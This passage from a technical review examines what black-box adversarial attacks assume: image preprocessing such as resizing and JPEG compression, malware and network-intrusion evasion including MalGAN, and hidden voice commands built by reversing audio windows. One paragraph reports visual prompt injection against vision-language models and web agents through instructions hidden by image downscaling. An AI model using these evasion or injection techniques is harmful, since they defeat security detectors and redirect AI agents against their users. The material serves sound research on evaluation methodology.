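| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 512 to 224 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear, 512 to 224 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The predictions use nothing about HopSkipJump except its result on the bare network, which suggests that the increase comes mainly from the geometry of resizing rather than a weakness of one algorithm. With unaware nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 pixels, the Boundary Attack's result rose from 4.6 on the bare network to 21.2, and that of Sign-OPT, another decision-based attack, rose from 5.7 to 24.8. Both increases are close to a factor of 4.57.

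Extra queries did not make up for the missing knowledge. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, a targeted attack, with between 500 and 50,000 queries, the unaware version's changes remained 4.5 to 4.8 times as large as the aware version's. A better algorithm didn't make up for it either. Sign-OPT was the weakest of the three untargeted attacks, but its aware version needed a change of 5.8, about a third of what the best unaware attack needed.

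A researcher who tests a new attack at the network's input and compares it with an older attack on full-size uploads could therefore report a fourfold improvement even if the new attack is no better. An attacker who doesn't know what preprocessing the target uses can often identify common kinds with a few hundred queries at most, but she has to include those queries in her count.

These figures are for the L2 norm. An L-infinity limit restricts each pixel separately, so changing pixels that the service ignores doesn't reduce how much an attacker can change the others. When a picture shrinks this much, an attacker can produce nearly any change of up to 0.05 at the network's input by changing the upload by no more than 0.05. The exceptions come from pixels that are already close to black or white and from small rounding errors. The drop that Wu and colleagues measured therefore probably occurred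 because the attacks failed to find adversarial examples within 1,000 queries, not because resizing removed them.

### Rounding and lossy compression

Resizing discards whole pixels or blends them, while saving a picture discards small differences in brightness. Common formats store 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels differ by 1/255 ≈ 0.004. If an attacker raises a pixel at level 128 by 0.001, the software rounds it back and the service receives 128. This happens even with lossless formats such as PNG.

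HopSkipJump uses the effects of small trial changes to the picture, which rounding can hide. Without rounding, the attack's average L2 change was 3.6. When Sitawarin and colleagues rounded the picture to 256 levels before classifying it, the same attack averaged 29.1 with default settings and 5.0 with the best settings they tried. A version that accounted for the rounding averaged 3.9.

The attacker can't use the resizing trick here, because rounding allows only certain pixel values. In the aware attack, she instead rounds or compresses each trial picture before uploading it. The service's own rounding then has little or no effect, so she knows which change reached the network. She uses that change to estimate the gradient at the network's input, then works backwards through a smooth approximation of the rounding or compression to decide how to alter the upload.

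| Preprocessing | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 levels | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

With JPEG compression at quality 60, the aware attack needed a smaller change than HopSkipJump needed on the bare network. A likely reason is that compression rounds numbers, so a small change that pushes a number past a rounding threshold becomes larger before it reaches the network. A test on the bare network overestimates what an unaware attacker can do through JPEG compression and may underestimate what an aware attacker can do.

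In those tests, the attacker received answers from the whole pipeline. In an experiment that leaves out encoding, the attacker develops the picture against a bare network, then sends it through a different system. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *How stealthy is stealthy?*. They used score-based attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 to make an image classifier label cats as dogs, then compressed the finished pictures as JPEG files. They counted a picture as having survived if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

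| Attack | Survived compression | Lost less than 0.3 | Median loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% | 0.50 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% | 0.50 |
| Square | 15.33% | 26.67% | 0.50 |
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 0.15 |

Panebianco and colleagues designed ECLIPSE, which makes coarser changes because it blurs its estimated gradients. They suggest that coarseness is also why Square did better than the two versions of SimBA. One of those versions, SimBA-DCT, changes patterns of light and dark across the picture instead of single pixels.

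Some of the damage may occur because the attacks stop too early. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so a typical loss of 0.15 would bring it back below that. The attacks with low survival rates made no allowance for compression. An attacker who knew about it could continue until she had a safety margin, or compress every trial picture and keep only the changes that survived.

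More recent tests give conflicting results on how well adversarial examples survive compression and blurring. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that predict where to click on a screenshot. Its untargeted attack succeeded 75.07% of the time on one model and 72.93% on another. After JPEG compression or a slight blur, the rates fell below 21% and 17%. The attack did not account for either operation, and according to the paper, the result does not establish robustness against an attack that does.

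By contrast, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that attacks on detectors of AI-generated images largely survived preprocessing. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression harmed the detectors more than it weakened the attack. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), six kinds of preprocessing, including JPEG and blur, also did little to protect two small image classifiers. On one of them, MobileNetV2, the defence's best success rate was 26% against the smallest adversarial changes and less than 9% against anything larger.

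An attack that skips encoding makes a hidden assumption. The resulting error varies too much for a reader to correct the published success rate by a standard amount, so the experimenter has to encode the pictures and test them again.

### Attacks that need the preprocessing but not the network

Some attacks exploit only t and require no knowledge of f. In a downscaling attack, the attacker hides a small picture inside a large one by altering only the pixels that the resizing method uses. For example, a person might see a sloth in the large picture, while the network receives a picture of a shark.

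Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures. He resized one picture in each pair to 2000×2000 pixels and the other to 299×299, the input size of the classifier Inception V3. He then copied each pixel of the small picture into the four pixels of the large one that bilinear resizing would read, which altered only about 9% of the large picture's pixels.

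| Classifier and resizing | Answer matches the large picture | Answer matches the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, 299 pixels | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| VGG16, 224 pixels | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Inception, 299 pixels, with antialiasing | 82.1% | 0.3% |

Inception recognised the hidden pictures about as well as it recognises ordinary ones. VGG16 takes smaller pictures, so its resizing read different pixels and the hidden picture never appeared. The stray pixels still made it misclassify many of the large pictures. Antialiasing, which averages over many more pixels, stopped the attack almost completely.

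This attack is black-box if the term only means that the attacker doesn't know the model, since the attacker never needs the network's weights, architecture or outputs. But the attacker does need the exact input size and resizing method. In 2020, an attacker could sometimes have guessed the method, because the popular software libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV used vulnerable resizing by default. Lohn notes that Pillow, another popular library, was harder to attack. A guess that is right for one service may therefore fail on another.

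Researchers have since adapted the idea to vision-language models by hiding written instructions that appear when the image is resized. *Chameleon* (2025) reports an average success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt to the model's answers.

The attack's success depends heavily on how much the picture is shrunk. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made pictures whose instructions models could not read at 512×512 pixels but could read after severe shrinking. Their best version succeeded 58.75% of the time on average against four commercial models. Average success was only 17.68% when they shrank the pictures to 128×128 pixels, and 6.85% at 224×224, so a high success rate at one scale is weak evidence about a service that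 uses another. In a test with agents that browse the web, the instructions changed what the agents did only about 4% of the time.

### Attacking without knowing the preprocessing

An attacker who can't find out what t is can prepare for several possibilities. Face-recognition systems are a good test because they usually detect, crop and resize a face before passing it to the network. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), earlier studies had varied the pictures during an attack to help the attack transfer, but still assumed that the surrogate and the target cropped and resized faces the same way.

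The paper's remedy is to average the loss over N different versions of the preprocessing:

L_ensemble(x′) = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(x′, Aᵢ).

Each Aᵢ either crops the picture using a randomly chosen face detector or resizes it using a randomly chosen method. The attacker looks for one change that works reasonably well for every Aᵢ. Instead of knowing the target's exact preprocessing, the attacker uses a list of plausible candidates, which an outsider can compile from public software. The list still belongs in S, particularly if the researchers chose it after seeing which system they would attack.

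Such a list needs to cover the details that matter most. For face recognition, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) concludes that these are the part of the picture the system samples and the scale it uses. Once those were fixed, the choice of interpolation method made little difference. Sitawarin and colleagues found a large gap between nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing, but they were shrinking much larger pictures and measuring the smallest change that an attack could find.

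The same approach works beyond images. Magika, Google's tool for identifying file types, reads only certain parts of each file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), transfer attacks did much worse when the surrogate read different parts of the file than the target did. Training several surrogates, each using a different guess about which bytes to read, raised the success rate above 90%. Testing only with matching preprocessing would have hidden both the problem and the extra work needed to solve it.

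### When the network alone is the target

A researcher can answer these criticisms by drawing the boundary around the network f. If she states in the paper that the attacker submits f's input directly and sees only its output, the attack is black-box with respect to that boundary, even though a photo service would resize images before passing them to f.

This reply is sound when somebody has that access. For example, a company might sell a network in a secure enclave that accepts 224×224 blocks of numbers, or a developer might test one component before building the rest of the product. Researchers comparing search algorithms on a given network can also choose this boundary, as long as they give every algorithm the same access. CIFAR-10 pictures are usually fed to networks at their original size, so there may be no resizing to leave out, though real files would still need valid pixel values.

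The declared threat model has to match the attacker's position in the real system. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) is unusually explicit about that position. Its attacker modifies the image after compression and uses the network's gradients, so the attack is white-box. The paper justifies this setup by noting that compression is a fixed step in practical systems.

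That justification works only if the attacker can alter the picture after its last compression. An attacker could do this by downloading a compressed photograph, changing its pixels and uploading it in a lossless format to a service that doesn't compress uploads. If the service compresses every upload, a customer would have to change the picture inside the company's servers.

Declaring the boundary also limits what a paper can conclude. From an attack's success against the network f, a reader can't infer how many queries an attacker would need against the service F, how large her change to the uploaded picture would be, or whether it would survive encoding. If the only preprocessing is resizing, an adversarial input for f can usually be turned into an upload that produces it, so success against f shows that F has adversarial examples, but not that a customer who knows nothing about t could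 find them with few queries.

Even that limited inference can fail with other preprocessing. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a classifier that helps operators align equipment in a particle accelerator. The deployed system rescales each series of measurements and pads it to a fixed length before classification. When the attack left out one of these steps, the classifier appeared 9 to 23 percentage points less robust than when the same adversarial examples were run through the deployed pipeline. In that pipeline, many of the examples broke the limits on what the attacker could change or no longer fooled the classifier. When the attack included the preprocessing, the two measurements nearly agreed.

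## Knowledge of the feature set in malware and network attacks

A malware scanner's feature extraction turns a program into a list of measurements, which an attacker can't run or upload to the scanner. She has to build a working program whose measurements fool the model, and she may not know what the scanner measures. By contrast, a resized picture is still a picture, so an attacker can upload it directly. Ling and colleagues point out that every image file becomes much the same grid of colour values, while designers can turn a Windows program into numbers in many different ways.

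*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives exact definitions for such cases. A feature mapping φ turns a real object z, such as a program, into a vector of numbers, x = φ(z). In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the vector that makes the model give x + δ the label she wants, subject to rules such as "features may be added but not removed". In a problem-space attack, she looks for a series of transformations T to the object itself that makes the model give φ(T(z)) that label.

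The attacker must have the tools to alter the object, and the altered object must still do its job, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive processing such as the removal of unused code.

An attacker who has found a good vector x + δ still needs a working object that produces it, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, the feature mapping φ usually has no inverse, since many programs can share one vector and some vectors match no program. It is not differentiable either, so she can't trace the model's gradient back to the program's code. Changing one feature also tends to change others. To add a call to a Windows function, for example, she may have to supply valid arguments and import a library. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, η. The model therefore receives x + δ + η, and the side effects may help the attack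 or ruin it.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can set the features to any permitted values, which is nearly true of pixels but seldom true of software or network traffic.

### How one packet changes several features

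Suppose a network intrusion detection system summarises each connection with five features. A malicious connection sends three packets of 100, 200 and 300 bytes over two seconds, and the attacker pads the last packet with 150 meaningless bytes.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 3 | 3 |
| Total bytes | 600 | 750 |
| Mean packet size | 200 | 250 |
| Largest packet | 300 | 450 |
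| Bytes per second | 300 | 375 |

Padding one packet changes four features. A feature-space attack might instead raise the mean packet size to 250 bytes and leave the other four features unchanged. No traffic matches that vector, because three packets with a mean of 250 bytes total 750 bytes, not 600.

Another feature-space attack might raise only the maximum packet size, to 450 bytes. Packets of 75, 75 and 450 bytes would have those features, but the attacker would have to cut 150 bytes from the first two packets, which may contain the commands that make the attack work.

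Real systems use many more features. elShehaby and Matrawy note that an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Some features also describe the target machine's replies, which the attacker doesn't control.

An experiment on features can make two separate assumptions. It can assume that the attacker knows which features the model uses, which is prior knowledge, and that she can set them directly, which requires access to the inside of the target pipeline. Declaring the feature list doesn't justify the second assumption.

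### MalGAN's declared assumption and its experiment

The best-known case is MalGAN, an attack on malware detectors by Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. The detectors read a list of 160 ones and zeros, which record whether a program calls each of 160 Windows system functions. (Such functions are known as APIs, short for application programming interfaces.)

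MalGAN trains two neural networks. One of them, the generator, takes a malware sample's list of functions and ten random numbers that add variety, and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each function. Numbers above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. MalGAN then adds the functions marked 1 to the sample. It never removes any, because removing one that the program needs may stop it from working. With only four functions, the sample (1, 0, 0, 1) and the output (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9) would give (1, 1, 0, 1).

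The other network, the substitute detector, is a surrogate model that supplies the gradients. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator adds functions to a batch of malware samples.
2. The target detector labels the altered samples and a batch of harmless programs.
3. The substitute learns to reproduce those labels.
4. The generator adjusts its weights to reduce the substitute's estimate that the altered samples are malware.

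In step 4, the generator minimises the average of log D(max(m, o)), where m is the original program's feature vector, o is the generator's output before rounding, and D is the substitute's estimated probability of malware. Taking the larger of each pair of entries in m and o lets the gradient reach the generator for every function the original program lacks.

MalGAN receives only labels from the target during the run, but it needs many of them. Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and in one setting used 60% of the collection to train MalGAN's two networks. Against a random forest (a detector that combines many decision trees), the detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes through the training data, which implies roughly 1.3 million labels for altered malware alone. Hu and Tan expect malware authors to obtain copies of publicly released detectors, which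 would make that many queries feasible.

Hu and Tan state that the attacker knows only "what kind of features" the detector uses. To justify this, they describe a test in which malware authors swap function names between harmless and malicious programs. If the detector's labels usually change, it probably reads function names. Hu and Tan did not run this test, and it would reveal only the type of feature, not which 160 functions the detector checks.

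In Hu and Tan's experiment, the attacker has the exact list of the target's features. The generator has 160 outputs and the substitute has 160 inputs, one for each feature. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the attacker knows "what features" the detector uses, which could mean the full list. If it does, they stated the assumption but gave no good reason to think a real attacker could meet it. If it means only the type of feature, the exact list is a hidden assumption.

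MalGAN also submits altered feature lists to the detector, whereas a real malware author can submit only programs. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) notes that MalGAN does not produce actual files, but treats the attack as realisable because it only adds features. This is reasonable if a malware author can add each function to a program without side effects that the detector picks up.

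### Results with matched and mismatched training data

Hu and Tan tested six detectors under two conditions. MalGAN and the detector shared a training set in the first, and each trained on its own 40% of the collection in the second. The table gives the percentage of the malware set aside for testing that the detectors caught.

| Detector | Same data: original | Same data: altered | Separate data: original | Separate data: altered |
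|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine | 93.13 | 0.00 | 92.78 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |
| Vote of all five | 95.64 | 0.00 | 94.45 | 0.00 |

Separate training data made almost no difference. But MalGAN and the detector used the same 160 functions as features in both conditions, and all the programs came from one website. The results show that the attacker didn't need the detector's training programs, but not whether she needed its feature list.

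Hu and Tan also tried an older gradient method on the random forest, with a substitute trained only on the original data. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. They explain that the altered programs were so unlike the training data that the substitute no longer predicted the forest's classifications. Retraining the substitute on the altered programs at every step cut the detection rate to 46.18% on the training malware, but only to 90.12% on the test malware. Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's near-zero detection rates to its generator, a neural network that can make more complex changes than the gradient method.

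### Criticism of the shared list

*Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification* (Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek) criticizes MalGAN for requiring an attacker who can fully identify the feature space, and for altering representations of programs instead of the programs themselves. Its design solves the second problem by making random sequences of changes to real Windows files.

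It doesn't solve the first problem. The "black box" in this design returns a label and its representation of each file, a vector of 2,350 features, which the attacker uses to train the substitute. An ordinary scanner would return only the label, so the attacker has more than oracle access, even though it submits real files.

Improved MalGAN, a 2019 successor, dealt with the shared list more directly. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), its designers compiled the attacker's and the detector's lists of functions from different datasets. They also ran the detector as a separate process that passed only its results to the attack, whereas the original MalGAN had loaded the detector into its own program. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) also includes the separate function lists among the main differences between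 the two versions.

These criticisms have not settled how researchers label such attacks. Ling and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has access only to the model's output. They classify MalGAN as black-box, even though they write that it assumes knowledge of the complete feature space. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a successor to MalGAN, still assumes that the attacker knows the types of features the detector uses, and it tests the attack on eight kinds of classifier.

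### Attacks that produce working programs

An attacker who produces a working program doesn't have to set features directly, but may still need to know what they are. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a target that reads the sequence of functions a program calls while it runs. The attack trains a surrogate on the target's labels, uses the surrogate's gradients to choose extra calls, and adds them to the malware without needing its source code. The extra calls, such as writing to a temporary file, do nothing important. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time against one neural network that reads sequences. The paper explicitly assumes that the attacker knows which types of call the target records.

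Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of an Android malware detector. Their attack transplants working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, usually within minutes. The attack is white-box even though it produces real apps, so a problem-space attack is not necessarily black-box.

The 2017 attack gym-malware needed no feature list. It used only the target's labels and ten general ways of altering a Windows file without breaking it. However, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) puts its success rate below 25%. Ling and colleagues write that its learning algorithm did little better than choosing the alterations at random.

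*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) provides better evidence about scanners whose features the attacker doesn't know. Its attack adds function imports to malware. Adding 20 imports reduced the share of malware that the paper's own test detector recognised from 87.5% to 30%. The researchers then submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which runs each file through dozens of commercial scanners. The number of scanners that flagged a file fell by 54.5% on average.

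The attack was much less effective than MalGAN, which cut detection rates to nearly zero, but it worked on real files and real products. Adding imports also changes a file's size and layout, so the drop in detections doesn't prove that the scanners use the same imports as the test detector. It does suggest that an attacker can evade many scanners without copying their feature lists.

### What the network-intrusion review found

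elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks on network intrusion detection systems published from 2022 onwards. They searched five databases and search engines using terms for adversarial evasion, intrusion detection and machine learning, then screened titles and abstracts before reading the full papers. They left out papers about defences, other fields and attacks that only poison training data or steal models. They chose 2022 as the starting point because an earlier survey had criticised older attacks as poorly tested for practical use, and they wanted to see whether newer ones were better.

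They organised what an attacker needs as an attack tree, a diagram that starts from her goal and branches into the conditions she must meet. One main branch is to alter the feature vector, which an outsider normally cannot access. The other is to alter packets. An outsider can do this, but she must keep the traffic valid and harmful, deal with side-effect features, and have most of the knowledge the first branch requires.

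The review doesn't report how many of the papers call an attack black-box while assuming knowledge of the target's features. Its one named example is Kuppa and colleagues' 2019 attack on anomaly detectors, which predates the period the review searched. The review therefore identifies a real problem without showing how common it is in recent work.

Knowing the features would not give an outsider oracle access either. An intrusion detection system sends its alerts to the staff who run the network, and the attacker usually sees no response. A malware author, by contrast, can often buy a scanner or upload files to one. Some threat models assume that the attacker controls the detection system and can query it. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that an attacker with that much control could get past the system by trial and error and would not need gradients.

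The paper counts an attack as practical only if it is black-box, alters real traffic, and keeps both the traffic and its malicious function working. It presents three attacks that it says meet these conditions, but puts "practical" in quotation marks because each has a drawback.

| Attack | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind padding, 2024 | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets, with no feedback | Can make the traffic easier to detect |
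| Indirect signals, 2025 | Adjusts traffic according to response times, processor use and dropped packets | The signals are unreliable and take a long time to collect |
| Surrogate models, 2023 | Changes a connection's duration, packets and bytes to fool models trained on captured traffic | Assumes access to half of the target's training data |

Only the first of the three clearly avoids privileged information. An outsider would have trouble measuring the detector's processor use, and few outsiders could get half of its training data. elShehaby and Matrawy still rate all three as completely black-box, which is consistent with how lenient their definition is about data.

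They also tested how quickly knowledge of a model's weights goes out of date. They attacked three detectors with full knowledge of the current models, then attacked the retrained detectors using day-old gradients. One neural network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 75.6% under the first attack, but only to 93.8% under the second. A support vector machine's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 15.0% under the first attack, but it lost no accuracy under the second. Daily retraining changes the weights but need not change the features, so a feature list can stay useful for much longer than a gradient.

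### Is the feature list public knowledge?

Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) defend the assumption that elShehaby and Matrawy reject. They argue that companies usually publish the type of feature their classifiers use, such as function calls. An attacker who knows the type can use every function of that type, several thousand in all, which will include everything the target records. Calls that the target ignores waste time and queries, but Rosenberg and colleagues say the attack remains just as effective.

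The first step is plausible, since security companies advertise their methods. The second depends on how many calls the attacker can add. Their own attack may add at most 70 calls to each stretch of 140. The target records 314 types of call, so if the attacker chose at random from 3,140 types, the target would record only about seven of her 70 additions. She would need about 700 additions to get the same effect, which would slow the malware down and might look suspicious.

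Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this case. They found no commercial classifier of this kind to try, so they built their own targets and gave the attacker the targets' list of 314 call types, minus two that would have disrupted the malware. They did test a wrong guess about the number of calls the target processes at a time. When the attacker assumed 100 and the true number was 140, the attack's success rate fell only from 87.96% to 87.94%. A similar test with a longer list of functions would have shown how much the list matters.

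Their argument also works less well for network traffic. A function call that the scanner doesn't record has no effect on its answer, but padding a packet changes several features at once. An attacker who pads packets without knowing the feature set may therefore make the connection look more suspicious.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of feature list as if they were the same:

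| Where the list comes from | Who could have it | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| The target's maker published it | Anyone who reads the documentation | Outsiders can attack this target while the list is current |
| The attacker guessed it from common practice | Anyone who knows the field | Outsiders can attack similar targets whose makers chose their features independently |
| The experimenter copied it from the target | An insider or someone who has reverse-engineered the product | People with inside knowledge can attack this target |

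An outsider can obtain a published feature list, but authors should still declare it as prior knowledge. Using a list copied from the target makes the attack grey-box under most definitions written for malware and network traffic, even if the authors declare it. MalGAN used a copied list on the grounds that an attacker could discover the type of feature, but this would justify only a guessed list.

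An attacker's guess about the target's features is hard to judge because the experiment can make it correct. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a popular collection of network traffic, comes with 80 features already calculated for each connection. If a researcher trains both the target and the surrogate on those features, the attacker's guess is bound to be right. A company that builds its own system may choose different features, and elShehaby has proposed choosing ones that attackers cannot easily change. To test a guess fairly, the researcher has to let someone else choose the target's features, or at least choose them without looking at the attacker's list.

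## Speech attacks that exploit common signal processing

Most speech systems process sound with the same few operations, so an attacker can guess how they work more easily than which of many plausible feature lists a malware scanner uses. Some attacks use only this general knowledge. They need no code, documents or weights from a particular target, but they work only if the target processes sound as most others do.

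### From a recording to a list of numbers

A digital recording of speech is a list of amplitudes, called samples, with usually 16,000 for each second. A conventional speech recogniser turns them into text in six steps:

1. Preprocessing removes silence, some background noise and frequencies above the range of speech.
2. Framing cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds (320 samples) long.
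3. A Fourier transform splits each frame into pure tones. The recogniser keeps each tone's magnitude, or strength, and discards its phase, which records where the tone's peaks fall in time.
4. A mel filter groups the tones into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, as in human hearing.
5. A logarithm and a second transform compress the bands into a short list of numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).
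6. A model turns the coefficients into probabilities for sounds or letters, and a decoder turns those into words.

The mel scale in step 4 converts a frequency f in hertz to 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700). The range from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers 521 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 covers only 138, so the recogniser keeps much less detail at high frequencies.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KenKu*, write steps 3 to 5 as one formula:

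MFCC(x) = C · log(B · |Ax|²).

A is the Fourier transform, B the mel filter and C the final transform. Some recognisers omit C, and others omit both B and C. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, note that neural networks had made C unnecessary and that features without it were becoming dominant. All these versions use |Ax|², which contains no phase. Two recordings that differ only in the phases within each frame therefore give the model identical input, even if they sound different to a person.

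### Playing short windows backwards

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes how to use this loss of information to disguise spoken commands. The attacker wants a voice assistant to obey "open the door" while anyone nearby hears only noise. The most successful method cuts a recording of the command into windows a few milliseconds long and plays each one backwards.

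A window of four samples shows why a recogniser might not notice. The Fourier transform of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i. The magnitude of a + bi is √(a² + b²), so the four magnitudes are 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The transform of the reversed window, [4, 3, 2, 1], is 10, 2−2i, 2, 2+2i, which has the same four magnitudes. This is true of any window of N samples, because reversing it changes each coefficient Xₖ to

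e^(2πik/N) · X̄ₖ,

where X̄ₖ is Xₖ with the sign of its imaginary part flipped. Neither the flip nor the multiplication changes the magnitude.

However, the match is guaranteed only when the reversed window is exactly one of the target's frames. Suppose the recording is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the attacker reverses each pair of samples to get 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. A frame covering the middle four samples originally held [1, 2, 3, 4] and now holds [0, 3, 2, 5]. Its magnitudes are now 10, 2.83, 6 and 2.83, and the highest tone has tripled from 2 to 6.

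The real attack has the same problem. It used windows as short as 1 millisecond, so a 20-millisecond frame may contain 20 reversed windows and begin in the middle of one. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues say that the windows need not line up with the target's frames, citing as evidence that the attack worked on systems whose frames they did not know. The mathematics makes the attack plausible, but only the tests show that real recognisers tolerate the remaining differences.

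They tried three other changes, alone or in combination:

- Random phase generation keeps each tone's magnitude but gives it a new phase. For example, it might replace 3+4i with 4+3i, since both have magnitude 5.
- High-frequency addition covers the command with loud tones above 8,000 hertz, which preprocessing should remove.
- Time scaling speeds the command up.

Random phase generation worked less often than window reversal. The researchers attribute this to not knowing which Fourier transform the target used or its settings, and expect that they could have tuned the method with that information. General knowledge of speech processing was enough to devise the method, but not to choose its best settings for a particular target.

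### Twelve systems and a 100% success rate

The tests covered ten systems that transcribe speech and two that recognise speakers. Seven of the twelve were proprietary online services.

| Systems | Where they ran | Feature extraction, as listed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Azure speaker services, Bing, Google, Houndify, IBM, Wit.ai | Online | Unknown |
| Kaldi, Kaldi-DNN, Sphinx | Local | MFCC |
| Intel Neon DeepSpeech | Local | Mel-frequency spectral coefficients |
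| Mozilla DeepSpeech | Local | End-to-end |

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues report 100% success for each of 12 phrases. For the transcription systems, this means every system tested on a phrase correctly transcribed at least one disguised recording of it. The researchers made many versions with different settings, submitted them, and kept the worst-sounding one that the system accepted. In all, the systems accepted about 20,000 recordings.

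This measure can hide a low success rate for individual recordings. If a system had a 20% chance of accepting each version, independently of the others, it would still accept at least one of ten 89% of the time. The actual rate seems to have been higher: in one set of 20 recordings, about 80% worked for each of four command phrases.

The attackers also had more freedom with some systems than with others. They could query the local systems without limit, so they distorted each word separately and tried the combinations. An attacker with 50 versions each of "pay" and "money" has 2,500 versions of "pay money" to try. Intel's system could not recognize the four standard commands, so the attackers replaced them with phrases from its training dataset.

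The attack took fewer than ten queries against the proprietary online services. The attacker starts with 1-millisecond windows, which sound the most distorted, and lengthens them by half a millisecond at a time until the service recognizes the command. No system recognized a recording made with windows shorter than 1 millisecond, and once a system recognized a recording at one window length, it also recognized those at all longer ones.

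The shortest usable window ranged from 1.00 milliseconds for Houndify to 3.36 for Bing. The attacker therefore gets the method from general knowledge and the window length from the target's responses. Without any queries, she could use a window of about 3.5 milliseconds for every target, but most targets would still recognize a more distorted command.

Playing the recordings through a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone made the attack less reliable. Google and Bing recognized all four commands, Houndify and IBM each recognized three, and Wit.ai recognized two. Kaldi-DNN recognized none of the first recordings but did recognize less distorted ones.

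The evidence that machines recognize these commands is much stronger than the evidence that people can't understand them. The 2019 work included no listening test and relied on hearing research to argue that people would not understand the commands. Later evidence casts doubt on this. *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that speech reversed in short segments remains highly intelligible to listeners. When Wu, Ma and colleagues played such commands to volunteers, 46.4% understood them after one hearing and 71.0% after two.

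### What *Hidden Voice Commands* assumes

An earlier attack made its reliance on common signal processing more explicit. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, describe a white-box attack and a black-box one. The black-box attack removes whatever a person might use to understand speech but a recogniser would ignore:

1. The attacker records a normal command and computes its mel-frequency coefficients.
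2. She turns the coefficients back into sound, adding noise. Details that the coefficients don't capture are lost.
3. She submits the result to the recogniser. If it fails to understand, she changes the settings to keep more detail.
4. If it succeeds, she listens to the result herself. If she can still understand it, she changes the settings to keep less.

She adjusts four settings by hand: the length of the frames, the distance between them, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients.

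The threat model assumes that the attacker does not know the specific algorithms the target uses, but that the target extracts information from sound "through some transform function such as an MFC" (mel-frequency cepstral transform), perhaps after preprocessing. The attacker can also submit recordings and see the transcriptions before the real attack, though the target may not always transcribe the same recording the same way.

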